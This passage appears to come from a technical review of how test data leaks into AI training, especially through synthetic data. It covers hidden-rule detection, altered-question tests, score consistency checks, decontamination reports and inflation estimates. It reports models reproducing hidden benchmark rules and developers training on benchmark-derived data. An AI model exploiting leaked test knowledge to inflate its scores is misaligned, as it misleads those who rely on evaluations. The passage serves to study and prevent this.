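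*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the test on Terminal-Bench 4.0, using a language model to identify possible hidden rules. While solving the tasks, K3.1 Pro stated at least one such rule on 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%), compared with 1 of 63 for K3. The paper also tried writing the start of each model's reasoning so that the model would go on to list its instructions. K3.1 Pro's lists included hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%), and K3's did on 6 of 66 (9.1%).

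One task was to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions did not mention vocal ranges, but K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. Some rules of this kind are conventional enough to guess, and asking for a list of instructions may encourage guessing. Guessing would also explain some of K3's results, but it does not easily explain why the newer model stated hidden rules so much more often.

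As with the base models, this does not show how the test information reached the models. The tests themselves may have been in the training data. Reinforcement learning on the same tasks could also teach a model their rules, because only attempts that followed the rules would earn a reward.

### Scores on changed questions

An auditor who can only obtain scores can compare performance on the original test with performance on changed or new questions. MaxxBench does this by altering the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents. One change requires lowercase filenames. In a replication for *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

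The changes may have made the tasks harder for any model, so the drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points are not estimates of inflation. The replication did not include a comparison model that was unlikely to have been prepared for DeepSWE. Mehta's results have the same limitation. Accuracy fell from 82% to 64% on reworded MMLU questions and by 8 points on GSM8K and HumanEval, but a clean model might also have done somewhat worse on the new wording.

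Rewording the test also misses some leakage. A model trained on reworded test questions may do just as well on another set of rewordings, because it has learned the solutions rather than the exact text. Newly written questions avoid this problem, but they must match the originals in difficulty, which Matton and colleagues' LBPP problems did not. New questions that follow the same recipe as the benchmark will also miss distribution leakage.

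### Scores that the stated method cannot produce

Arithmetic alone can sometimes expose a faulty evaluation. For a test with two classes, accuracy is the average of sensitivity (the share of positive cases that the model identifies) and specificity (the same for negative cases), weighted by the number of cases in each class. One of the suspect studies of preterm birth reported a sensitivity of 91.39%, a specificity of 97.33% and an accuracy of 94.47%. The database has 38 preterm births and 262 others, so the accuracy should have been about

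(38 × 91.39 + 262 × 97.33) / 300 = 96.58%.

The study had used oversampling to increase the number of preterm cases to 244. Using 244 instead of 38 in the calculation gives 94.47%, the published figure. This strongly suggests that the test data included the synthetic cases.

The calculation is approximate because the study averaged its scores over five rounds of cross-validation, and the mix of cases could vary between rounds. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, therefore checked all 918 ways of distributing the real cases among five test sets. None could produce the three published scores, but at least one distribution could if there were 244 preterm cases. Vandewiele and colleagues had to rebuild the study to reach the same conclusion.

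For a single test set, the method checks every possible number of correct answers in each class. In one of Fazekas and Kovács' examples, a test with 1,000 positive and 6,000 negative cases has about six million combinations. Only two of them fit the three reported scores, and changing the accuracy from 0.6801 to 0.6811 leaves none. The check works less well when papers round their scores heavily or report few of them.

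An inconsistency proves that the scores and the stated method don't match, but not that there was leakage. It could also come from a typing error or an unusual definition, as in an influential paper on skin lesions that calculated specificity in a non-standard way. The check also misses any leak that does not change the number of test cases. A network trained on neighbouring slices of the test patients' scans would produce consistent scores, as would a language model that had memorised the benchmark. Tests using random labels and file properties, which exposed leaks in medical imaging, can reveal problems this check misses, but they require the dataset and some new training.

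### Correcting a contaminated score

Finding a leak does not show what the score would have been without it. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers deliberately add some randomly chosen test items to the training data, record how many copies of each they add, and keep other items out. After training, the developers compare the model's membership scores for the two groups, which lets them convert any other test item's membership score into an estimated probability that the item leaked.

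One way to correct the benchmark score is to give less weight to items that probably leaked. Another method also estimates whether the model would have solved each item without the leak, based on how a second language model does on it. The combined estimate for an item is

p × q + (1 − p) × y,

where p is the probability that the item leaked, q is the estimated chance of solving it without a leak, and y is 1 if the model got it right and 0 if not. Suppose the model solves an item that has a 90% chance of having leaked, and that it would otherwise have had a 40% chance of solving. The item then counts as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 of a correct answer. The corrected score is the average over all items.

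Wei and colleagues tested this on the Hubble models, which come in pairs. Both models in a pair have the same training, except that one also receives between 1 and 256 copies of some test items. The other model's score shows what the first would have scored without the leak. The researchers simulated tests of 500 MMLU questions, 30% of them leaked. The table gives the typical error of the estimated score, in percentage points.

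| Leaked questions | No correction | Less weight for likely leaks | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium, 64 or 256 copies | 10.3 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The combined estimate works very well when many copies of randomly chosen questions leaked. A single copy is nearly impossible to detect, but it inflates the score very little. When the leaked questions were easy, the score was already nearly accurate because the model would have solved them anyway, and both corrections made it much less accurate. A developer who doesn't know which questions leaked can't be sure that a correction will help.

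The method takes little work for the developer. About ten planted items were enough to calibrate the leak probabilities, though estimating whether the model would have solved an item without a leak took several hundred clean ones. The planted texts don't need to come from the benchmark. Giving likely leaks less weight reduced the error on heavily leaked MMLU questions from 13.1 points to 5.5 with calibration on Wikipedia passages, and to 4.7 with calibration on MMLU itself.

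Results may be worse for synthetic data, because Wei and colleagues tested only exact copies. Reworded items leave a weaker trace in the model, so a correction calibrated on exact copies would probably miss many of them. Developers could also plant reworded items, but nobody appears to have tried this. The method also counts any improvement on unleaked items as genuine, so it does not correct for distribution leakage.

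Only the developer can plant items, and only before or during training. An outside auditor who later finds that a model has memorised part of a benchmark has no comparable items whose exposure during training was randomised and recorded. The developer also has to record which items it planted and how often, and share the record if others are to check the correction. Some developers may be willing, since the makers of the Apertus models have already planted texts in their training data to study memorisation.

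## Keeping the generator away from the test set

Leaks through a generator are easier to prevent than to detect. With a fixed dataset, prevention mostly requires doing the steps in the right order. Language models need more precautions because the developer usually neither controls nor knows the generator's training history.

### Splitting first

The data has to be split before any other step, and by person rather than by record, just as it does without synthetic data. A generator fitted on half of a patient's recordings will pick up traits that the other half shares, so restricting it to the training set achieves little if the patient is in both sets. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* cites a study of Parkinson's disease and voice that split the data by subject and oversampled only within the training set. Its accuracy of 83% to 87% is lower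 than in many studies that split recordings at random, but it is a better estimate of accuracy on new patients.

After splitting the data, the developer fits the generator on the training set alone and adds its output only to that set. Synthetic examples in the validation set would favour models that suit the generator's errors. In the test set, they would measure performance on artificial cases. In van Breugel and colleagues' experiment with GANs, this measure was about 10 points too high.

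Cross-validation makes mistakes more likely because every patient takes a turn in the test set. Suppose a developer divides 100 patients into five folds of 20, and each round tests on one fold and trains on the other four. To save time, the developer fits one generator on all 100 patients and uses its output in every round. The generator produces near copies of 30 patients, six from each fold, with the correct diagnoses.

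In round 1, which tests on fold A, the six copies of A's patients are leaks. The other 24 do little harm because their originals are already in the training set. Each copy leaks only in the round that tests its original, so by the end the developer has tested models on 30 of the 100 patients after training those models on copies of them. The other 70 may also have influenced the generator in less visible ways. Since every fold leaks equally, the five scores may agree closely, and the developer could mistake this agreement for reliability.

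The table shows which test folds the generator's output can leak under this procedure and three others.

| Procedure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Patients exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit once on all five folds | A | B | C | D | E | 100 |
| Fit once on B to E, then reuse | none | B | C | D | E | 80 |
| Refit each round, but keep earlier rounds' synthetic data | none | B | C | D | E | 80 |
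| Refit each round and discard earlier synthetic data | none | none | none | none | none | 0 |

The second and third procedures are easy to mistake for safe ones because, in each round, the developer doesn't fit a generator on that round's test fold.

### The five rules of PaMIR

Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026), in *PaMIR*, built these precautions into software. PaMIR is a benchmark for predicting loan defaults, with 19 public datasets and about 1.24 million rows. One of its tools measures whether adding synthetic rows to the training data improves predictions for real rows that the model has not seen. It applies five rules in every round of cross-validation:

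1. The software splits the data before fitting any generator, and gives the generator only that round's training rows.
2. It resets the generator between rounds, so that nothing learned in one round carries over to the next.
3. It adds synthetic rows to the training data and never to the held-out data.
4. It refuses ready-made synthetic rows and pretrained generators unless the user supplies a separate one for each round or vouches that sharing one is safe.
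5. It counts the synthetic rows that exactly match a held-out row but no training row.

The second rule matters because every test row in one round was a training row in the round before. Liashkov and colleagues give a slightly different reason, that most of the next round's training rows are the current round's test rows. With five folds, only a quarter of them are, but the rule is still necessary.

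For the fifth rule, the software converts each row into a hash, a short code that is the same for identical rows and almost certainly different for any others. Comparing codes is fast, but a difference in data type can hide a copy. A real table might store an applicant's age as the whole number 35, while a generator may return the decimal 35.0 and a file of synthetic rows may contain the text "35". These can produce three different codes, so the software could count zero copies even if the generator had reproduced every held-out row. To prevent this, the software converts the training, held-out and synthetic rows to the real table's data types before hashing them.

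The software also counts every matching row, so a generator that produces one memorised applicant a hundred times gets a count of 100. It ignores matches that are also in the training data, since the generator could have copied those legitimately.

A count of zero is weak evidence that a generator was fitted without the held-out rows, because the check finds only exact copies. Liashkov and colleagues tried their tool with a simple generator that copies training rows and adds a little random noise to each value. The check correctly found no matches to held-out rows, because the generator had never received any. But if someone had fitted the same generator on the held-out rows, the check would still have found no matches, because the noise would have altered the copies. Conversely, in a table with only a few coarse columns, a generator fitted without the held-out rows could match some of them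 by chance.

A developer can at least test the check by adding a held-out row to the synthetic data and seeing whether the check flags it. Liashkov and colleagues do something similar for their eight tests of leakage in the real tables. They recreate the leak each test should catch and confirm that the test catches it, because a working test that finds no leak gives the same result as a broken one.

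### Three medical protocols

*Impact of data synthesis strategies for the classification of craniosynostosis* used 496 head scans to study the classification of premature skull fusion. The researchers kept only each patient's latest scan before surgery, so no patient could be in both the training and test sets. In each of four rounds, they set aside a quarter of the scans for testing only and fit three generators on the other 372. A classifier trained only on synthetic images reached 96.0% accuracy, less than one percentage point away from a classifier trained on the real scans.

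The model data also served as the validation set for choosing the best version of the classifier. The generators had been trained on the same scans, so the validation scores were probably too high. This could have led to a worse version being chosen, but it could not have leaked the evaluation data.

A smaller leak can occur before the data is split. One generator aligned all the scans to an average head shape from a model its developers had already published, and they chose their classifier because it had done best in one of their previous studies. If those projects included some of the same patients, some information about the evaluation data leaked in. The effect would be small, because an average shape contains very little information about any one child.

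*Histopathological Assessment of Myocardial Ischemia-Reperfusion Injury Using Transformer-Based Artificial Intelligence* calls its procedure "split-before-generate". The researchers divided 1,280 slides of heart tissue by patient or animal, and only then fitted a GAN on image tiles from the training set. They stored the synthetic tiles in a separate folder, with file names starting with "syn_". The image loader skips any file with that prefix during validation and testing, so a misplaced synthetic tile cannot enter the test set unnoticed. They also removed synthetic tiles that closely resembled real ones.

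With these precautions, the synthetic tiles raised the main classifier's accuracy only from 94.2% to 94.4%, which was not statistically significant. However, the description of the protocol is inconsistent. It names different GAN designs in different places, and gives the synthetic share of the training images as both 12.6% and at most 10%. Another team therefore could not repeat the procedure exactly or be sure which generator the safeguards applied to.

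Abidalkareem, Ibrahim and Zhuang (2026) describe the most thorough of the three protocols in *Diffusion-augmented contrastive learning for diabetic retinopathy severity classification*. They graded eye disease in 3,662 retinal photographs, using five-fold cross-validation. In each round, they trained a new diffusion model from scratch on that round's training images, generated 11,000 synthetic images, and discarded them before the next round. They used a list of the round's test images to exclude those files from every stage of training, and a program confirmed the exclusion before each run.

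Abidalkareem and colleagues also used the synthetic images only without labels, in a first stage that teaches a network to recognise visual features. They then trained the final classifiers on real, labelled photographs. They present this as a second, independent safeguard. It does prevent a copied test image from entering training with its diagnosis as a label. But a network can also benefit from unlabelled images that resemble the test set, so this safeguard would not fully replace separating the folds.

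The protocol still has two weaknesses. The researchers chose settings such as the learning rate using 10% of the first round's training data, or about 290 images. Each of those images was a test image in one of the other four rounds, so around 8% of the test images influenced the settings. The effect is probably slight, because they did only limited manual tuning. The protocol also splits the data by image rather than by patient, so two photographs of the same person could fall in different folds.

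Separating the folds did not ensure that the results would hold at other clinics. Accuracy was 95.1% in cross-validation but 78.4% on photographs from a second collection, which the researchers had kept out of development.

### Recording seeds and teachers

A developer who generates training data with a language model can't list everything that went into the generator, but can record what goes in from then on. A useful record gives each synthetic example's seed, the seed's source dataset and split, the prompt, and the exact model version. If a test question later turns up among the seeds, the developer can use the record to delete everything made from it. That would be about 300 examples at Self-Instruct's rate. A text search would miss any that the model had reworded beyond recognition.

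Few outsiders can reconstruct such a record afterwards. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) introduces ModSleuth, an AI system that tries to do so from papers, code and dataset descriptions. Starting from four unusually well-documented language models, it found 1,060 dependencies on other models and datasets, counting only those that a second AI model could confirm. Some chains of dependencies were eight steps long. The main paper on one model, DR Tulu, attributes its training data to OpenAI models, but an appendix mentions data from another tool, whose code uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default.

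The same search found cases where developers drew on a benchmark for training and also used it for evaluation. Olmo 3's developers took constraints for reinforcement-learning prompts from IFEval, a test of following instructions, and then reported an IFEval score. NVIDIA used data derived from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, in the reinforcement learning of Nemotron 3 Super, and reported that benchmark as a main result. Readers of the scores would want to know about this overlap, though it does not necessarily mean that test items were copied.

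For another model, Nemotron-Cascade, NVIDIA instead removed every fine-tuning example that came from a software project in SWE-bench Verified. This is equivalent to a subject-level split, which keeps all of a patient's scans on the same side. Two repairs to the same project share code and conventions, and a search for matching text would not catch that overlap.

Adhikesaven and colleagues stress that their system finds only dependencies that developers have disclosed. A short list may mean that a model has few dependencies or that its developer disclosed little, so the lists can't show which of two models is cleaner.

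### Checking each stage separately

Test items can enter training through seeds, prompts, outputs or reinforcement-learning tasks, and a check at one stage can miss items that enter at another. Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 show that developers check at different stages.

Checking the seeds is most useful when the generator will make test items harder to recognise. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a collection of web text machine-translated into 36 languages, searched the source documents for benchmark text before translating them. Searching the translations instead would have required every benchmark in every language.

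Prompts can leak a test's typical features even if they contain none of its questions. *MiST* (2026), a report on language models for cybersecurity, describes a rare precaution against this. Most of its benchmarks are multiple-choice, so the developers never asked their generators for multiple-choice questions. This keeps the test's format out of the synthetic data, but not its topics.

Developers should also keep test failures out of the prompts. Suppose a model gets 40 of 500 test questions wrong, most of them about probability, and its developer asks a teacher model for thousands of probability problems. The new data then depend on the test results, even if the teacher never receives a test question. The developer can avoid this by using a separate development set to find the model's weaknesses. That set should be checked for overlap with the test set, because anything they share will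 influence the prompts. *Optimsyn* (2026) describes a method that adjusts its instructions to a generator according to how the resulting examples affect performance on a validation set. The paper reports almost no overlap between that validation set and its medical and general benchmarks.

Checking the outputs can catch test questions that the generator recites from memory. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) searched finished synthetic textbooks and discarded any book that shared a run of 13 words with a test item. But a low match count is hard to interpret once a model has reworded the text. Niklaus and colleagues found matches to benchmarks in 841 documents per billion tokens of their original web text, and in an average of 735 after language models had rephrased it. Rephrasing may have removed some test questions, or only made them harder to find. The same problem affects their comparison of generators,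 in which the model family with the most matches had 1.35 times as many as the family with the fewest.

Reinforcement-learning tasks need a separate check because they often come from different sources and include answers or scoring programs. *Olmo 3* (2025) concentrated its decontamination on midtraining, a late stage of pretraining, because models remember best what they learn near the end. It searched for every part of each benchmark in its evaluation suite, including the official training parts, since it sometimes tested on those too. The ZebraLogic puzzles that Spiesberger and colleagues later found were in the reinforcement-learning data, which is used after midtraining.

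### What developers report removing

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* gives one of the most detailed accounts. NVIDIA compared its post-training data with 30 benchmarks and had a language model judge the likely matches. It removed 14,793 fine-tuning examples and 5,878 reinforcement-learning tasks, about 0.09% of the total. The removed items matched 6% of all the benchmark questions and a quarter of those in MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Some were Chinese translations that asked for a slightly different quantity, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator.

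They also measured how much the judge misses, which few developers do. They altered benchmark questions in 13 ways, including paraphrase, translation and cropping, and mixed them with similar questions from other benchmarks in the same fields. The judge caught 87.5% of the altered questions from Terminal-Bench and 79.1% of those from GPQA. Some of the missed questions had changed so much that they may no longer have been useful for the test. The search had a larger gap because it covered only the users' messages and the task prompts. It would have missed a test question that a teacher recited in its answer, for example when asked to write an exam.

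*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, lists synthetic data built from benchmark problems as one way for test items to enter training data. The models' developers removed 197,149 matches from 88,625 documents, and state that their search cannot find paraphrases or translations. About 87% of the matches were near-exact copies, as expected from a search for shared runs of eight words. The match rate was highest in a set of reasoning examples for fine-tuning, which the developers had not finished cleaning when they collected the figures.

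*MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on medical language models, breaks down the number of removed examples by dataset and benchmark, so readers can see which scores those examples might have affected. The developers removed 59 of 214,648 synthetic questions and 18 of 24,061 synthetic patient cases. They also compared the patient cases with the questions from their own evaluation.

The share of data removed does not show how clean the rest is. *MiST* removed 3.78% of its examples, about 40 times NVIDIA's share. Most of the removed examples were synthetic and based on public catalogues of software vulnerabilities and attack methods, which the benchmarks also refer to. A single shared run of 13 words was enough to remove an example, so an official description of a vulnerability could be enough. The higher figure may reflect a stricter rule or a narrower subject rather than more leakage.

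Public information about the leading closed models is less specific. *claude fable 5*, an online copy of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists synthetic data as part of a proprietary training mix. *Benchmark Contamination*, a set of notes on the company's earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes decontamination of the whole training collection and says some leakage is inevitable. Neither description lets an outsider work out how much test material the synthetic data contained.

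### When nobody knows what the teacher was trained on

All of these precautions begin when the developer obtains the generator, so they can't undo anything it learned earlier. PaMIR's fourth rule has the same limit, because a user can vouch for a pretrained generator but the software can't confirm that the user is right.

The developer can still ask the teacher's maker which benchmarks it removed from the training data and what the data's cutoff date is. If the maker doesn't answer, the developer can test whether the teacher reproduces a benchmark's questions verbatim, although a negative result does not rule out exposure. Filtering the teacher's outputs removes recognisable test questions, but not the subtler signals that a contaminated teacher can pass on through unrelated data.

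Changing the teacher model helps only if developers know more about the new model's training data. Adhikesaven and colleagues describe how the Olmo 3 developers recreated several synthetic datasets with Alibaba's Qwen models instead of Meta's Llama, which has a more restrictive licence. This addressed the licensing problem, but Qwen's training data are not public either, so the same change would not settle whether a dataset was contaminated.

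The best remedy is to write the final test after the developer has fixed the teacher, seeds, prompts, filters, training mixture and choice of model. No teacher can have trained on questions that did not yet exist, so this works even when the teacher's training data are secret. Keeping an existing test hidden until the end, as the heart-tissue researchers did with their test labels, prevents developers from tuning to it but can't remove what a pretrained generator has already learned about it.

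The new questions must be written from scratch, because writers who adapt problems from the web or ask a language model for ideas may reproduce questions that the teacher has already seen. If the developers use the test's results to plan the next round of synthetic data, they will need another test for the resulting model.

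## How much of a synthetic-data gain to believe

A fresh test can also show how much of a gain credited to synthetic data is genuine. Suppose a company trains a model with and without a new set of synthetic mathematics problems. The synthetic data raise the model's score on a public benchmark from 60% to 72%. On new questions that match the benchmark in subject, format and difficulty, but were written after the training data were finalized, they raise it from 55% to 59%. Only 4 of the 12 points carry over to the new questions. The gap between the two tests grows from 5 points to 13, and Thankaraj and colleagues call this 8-point increase the Inflation Score.

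### The uncertainty in a measured gain

All four scores contain some chance error. If the errors are independent and each test has 250 questions, the standard error of the Inflation Score is

√[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.72 × 0.28 + 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.59 × 0.41) / 250] ≈ 0.061,

or about 6 points. Two standard errors either side of 8 gives a range from −4 to 20, so the result fits both no inflation and a gain that is nothing but inflation. With 1,000 questions per test, the standard error is about 3 points and the range is 2 to 14.

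The errors would be independent if the two models had answered different questions. When both answer the same ones, an unusually hard batch lowers both scores and mostly cancels out of the difference. The remaining uncertainty comes from questions that only one of the models gets right. If the new model newly solves a share g of all n questions and newly fails a share l, the standard error of the change is

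√[(g + l − (g − l)²) / n].

Suppose g is 18% and l is 6% on the benchmark, while g is 10% and l is 6% on the fresh test. The gains are still 12 and 4 points, but the standard error of the Inflation Score falls to 3.9 points with 250 questions and 2.0 with 1,000. If the errors were independent, the two models would disagree on 46% of the benchmark questions, which is a lot for two versions of the same model. The calculation requires the result for each question as well as the totals.

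These figures leave out the randomness of training. The same recipe run twice gives two slightly different models, so the company should train each version several times. It should also give the version without synthetic data the same amount of training on other data, because otherwise the gain may come from the extra training alone.

A difference in difficulty between two tests can look like inflation. A model that improves from 60% to 72% on one test gains 12 points, and its odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of about 1.7. On a much harder test, the same improvement in odds would raise its score from 10% to 16%, a gain of only 6 points. The Inflation Score would then be 6 without any leakage. This is a reason to be cautious about the unchanged score on Matton and colleagues' harder coding test.

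A fresh test can also hide inflation if it follows the benchmark's pattern too closely. When Spiesberger and colleagues added semantic duplicates of half of MuSR to ordinary training data, scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points. The 4 points that carried over in the example could therefore be specific to the benchmark's pattern. A third test, with the same mathematics in an unfamiliar form, would help separate that effect from broader skill. If scores on it rose only from 50% to 51%, roughly 8 of the 12 points would come from familiarity with the benchmark's own questions, 3 from familiarity with its pattern and 1 from broader skill. Measuring such small differences takes thousands of questions.

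Correcting the benchmark score is not yet a substitute for new questions. Wei and colleagues suggest testing their correction on pairs of models trained on reworded items, which would show whether the correction could replace new questions.

### Gains from text unlike the benchmark

Some gains remain after text that overlaps with the test is removed. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, a small base model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, generated text from only the marker that begins a document. The researchers removed samples that shared eight consecutive words with a test question, then trained the same model on about 5 million tokens of the rest. Its GSM8K score rose. Training on the same amount of ordinary text did not raise the score, so extra training alone does not explain the gain.

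They split this text by its similarity to GSM8K questions, using a threshold of 0.35. The gains were nearly identical above and below that threshold.

Of the designs discussed here, this one gives the best protection against semantic duplicates in the synthetic data, because texts with a similarity below 0.35 are unlikely to include any. When Spiesberger and colleagues used the same embedding model to search for duplicates of coding tasks, almost none of the least similar candidates they examined were duplicates, compared with 60% to 85% of those above 0.8. For MuSR, the closest texts reached only about 0.4, and a manual review found no duplicates. However, few of the Qwen samples exceeded 0.35, and those that did may have had little to do with GSM8K, so the comparison does not show what real duplicates would have added.

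The experiment also cannot rule out leakage before the synthetic data existed. Qwen wrote the synthetic text, so anything it contained about GSM8K was already in the model. If Qwen's pretraining included GSM8K questions or many problems like them, further training could have made that knowledge easier to use. The same procedure did not improve LLaMA-3.2-1B on GSM8K. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* attributes such differences to abilities that a model gained in pretraining but does not fully use. That explanation is consistent with both real mathematical skill and contaminated pretraining.

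Some evidence against word-for-word recall comes from Pythia-6.9B, a model with documented training data. After the model was trained on its own output, the number of passages it could recite fell from about 540 to 34, while its ARC-Challenge score rose by about 2.5 points. But those passages came from general pretraining text, not from test questions, and a model that can no longer recite a question can still retain the correct answer.

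The GSM8K gain was also temporary. With the sampling setting used for the split, it peaked early, then faded towards the starting score over 40 passes through the data. A developer who used the GSM8K score to decide when to stop training would report the peak.

### Removing overlapping questions from the score

Udandarao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining*, measured how much of a gain came from overlap. They trained a model to answer spoken questions in text, adding two synthetic datasets to its web recordings. For Krist, a language model lightly rewrote web pages and a speech program read them aloud. For Quest, a language model answered questions found on web pages. The table gives percentage accuracy on three tests, where guessing scores 25%.

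| Training audio | Spoken-Web-Questions | Spoken-TriviaQA | Spoken-LLaMA-Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web recordings only | 42.7 | 32.2 | 47.3 |
| Web and Krist | 43.4 | 29.2 | 52.0 |
| Web and Quest | 42.7 | 34.7 | 66.3 |
| All three, 59% web | 43.8 | 31.5 | 51.0 |
| All three, 40% web | 43.3 | 31.7 | 49.3 |

They searched the text behind the synthetic audio for runs of 6 to 13 tokens that also appeared in the test questions and answers. This loose rule flagged 0.4% of Spoken-Web-Questions, 2.5% of Spoken-TriviaQA and 7.7% of Spoken-LLaMA-Questions (23 of its 300 questions), including many false alarms. Nearly all the matches came from Krist. They then compared each model's score without the flagged questions to its average score after removing the same number of questions at random.

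The largest effects were on Spoken-LLaMA-Questions, where removing the 23 flagged questions lowered the scores of models trained with Krist by 1.4 to 2.1 points. Because those questions make up so little of the test, a drop of 2.1 points means the model did about 27 points better on them than on the rest. It may have learned their answers from Krist, or they may be easier because they concern facts that many web pages mention. The web-only model's accuracy on the same questions would help distinguish these explanations.

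Udandarao and colleagues conclude that contamination does not play a major role, since the gains on this test, which they give as 3.7 to 19 points, far exceed the effect of removing the flagged questions. This argument is convincing for Quest, which had the largest gain and almost no overlap, but not for the mixture with 40% web audio. That mixture gained only 2.0 points, about as much as the largest effect of the overlap. Most of the overlap effects were not statistically significant, but the researchers used a strict threshold of 1%, and with 23 flagged questions they could easily have missed a real effect.

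The search would also have missed semantic duplicates. Like the brain-tumour study in which scores held steady without the duplicates, this design changes which questions count toward the score but doesn't change the training data. If the overlapping texts also improved answers to other questions, the "clean" score still includes that benefit.

Few copied questions can have contributed to Quest's average gain of 7.2 points, but the gain was narrow. Almost nine-tenths of it came from one of the three tests, and the score on another did not change. The researchers suspect that Quest's question-and-answer format helped the model adapt to the tests. If so, part of the gain came from practice at the test task.

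### Facts the base model could not know

*ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that synthetic data can teach something new. The benchmark pairs a new body of text with questions that a model can answer only if it has learned from that text. One version, Geminon, describes invented creatures, including their types and abilities. The other uses news published after the model's training data ended. The researchers plan to replace both every quarter, before new models can learn the answers.

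They trained a Gemma 3 model on the text, had it write synthetic documents, and trained a fresh copy of the same base model on those documents, so the synthetic data could not pass on knowledge from a stronger teacher. The table shows the share of questions that models with 1 and 4 billion parameters answered correctly. The questions ask about facts supported by about 200 separate documents for Geminon and at least 200 for News. In the last row, the generator used differential privacy, which limits how much any single document can influence the output.

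| Training data | Geminon, 1B | Geminon, 4B | News, 1B | News, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 1.1% | 9.6% | 14.1% |
| Original text | 88.2% | 96.4% | 51.3% | 70.4% |
| Synthetic text | 86.3% | 92.5% | 53.0% | 65.5% |
| Synthetic text, weak privacy (ε = 100) | 6.9% | 13.7% | 13.7% | 20.6% |

The larger model gained 96% as much from ordinary synthetic text as from the original text on Geminon, and 91% as much on News. Prior knowledge can't explain the Geminon result, because Geminon's creatures did not exist before the researchers generated them.

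Models trained on synthetic text learned very few of the facts that appeared in only one document. The larger model correctly answered 2.1% of questions about them after training on synthetic text, 5.0% after training on the original text and 0.9% after training on neither. This suggests that a test question is less likely to reach a generator's output if it appeared only once in the generator's training data than if it was copied across the web, though benchmark questions differ from facts about invented creatures.

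Liu and colleagues also found that similarity to the source text was a poor guide to how much models learned from the synthetic text. With stronger privacy (ε = 10), the generator kept the style of the documents but lost most of the facts. The larger model's accuracy on Geminon fell from 92.5% to 3.9%, while a standard measure of similarity between the synthetic and original texts fell only from 0.83 to 0.73.

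This benchmark is meant to test whether synthetic data preserves answers from the source text, so semantic duplicates are not a flaw in it. A high score is evidence that the synthetic data preserved facts, but it is little evidence about reasoning. A company that claims better mathematical reasoning needs to test it on new problems whose solutions are not in the source text.

### Looking for inflation across many models

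An outside analyst can look for inflation without any training data by comparing benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by fitting the formula

score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply the score rises with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

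The paper tests for benchmark gaming by estimating each model's capability twice, once from benchmarks on which at least one of eight large developers had publicly reported a score and once from benchmarks that none of them had reported. Because the unreported benchmarks were newer and harder, the comparison includes only benchmarks from 2024 or later, 9 reported and 10 unreported. Capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to two or three months of progress by the leading models at the rates in the paper. The difference was not statistically significant, since random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences as large, with p-values from 0.1 to 0.37.

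This is evidence against large inflation across most models on the benchmarks that developers advertise, but it does not rule out modest inflation. On a benchmark with α = 1 and a score near 50%, 0.12 units equals about 3 points, as much as many reported gains from synthetic data. The average could also hide a few badly contaminated models, such as ERNIE, whose average fell by 16.6 points when its leaked answers were counted as wrong.

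The comparison would miss leakage that raises both groups of benchmarks. Developers can train on data that resemble a public benchmark without reporting a score on it, and semantic duplicates of its questions can appear in ordinary web text. The two groups also cover different subjects, so a difference between them may not come from gaming. Ho and colleagues did not examine training data, so their result does not show how much synthetic data contributed to any model's score.

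### Dose and later training

The effect of a leak depends on how often the test appeared in the training data and on what the model was trained on afterwards. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The test set has 5,000 competition problems that require a written solution, not a choice between options. Up to 10 copies had little effect on the share of problems solved, but around 100 copies raised it sharply. For the largest model, with 344 million parameters, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text.

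When the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, the models solved almost none of them, no matter how many copies of the originals they had seen. They had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics. This may not hold for larger models, which have more skill to build on. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on exact copies of half of MuSR, its score on the other half also rose by about 20 points.

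Later training can erase memorised answers. Training on more fresh text improved the clean models' predictions of the MATH solutions but worsened those of heavily contaminated models. Fine-tuning on MATH's official training problems likewise improved predictions of the test solutions in models trained on fewer than 10 copies and worsened them in models trained on more. On problems with changed numbers, fine-tuning improved predictions in 14 of 17 cases, so most models became better at new problems even though some had lost memorised solutions.

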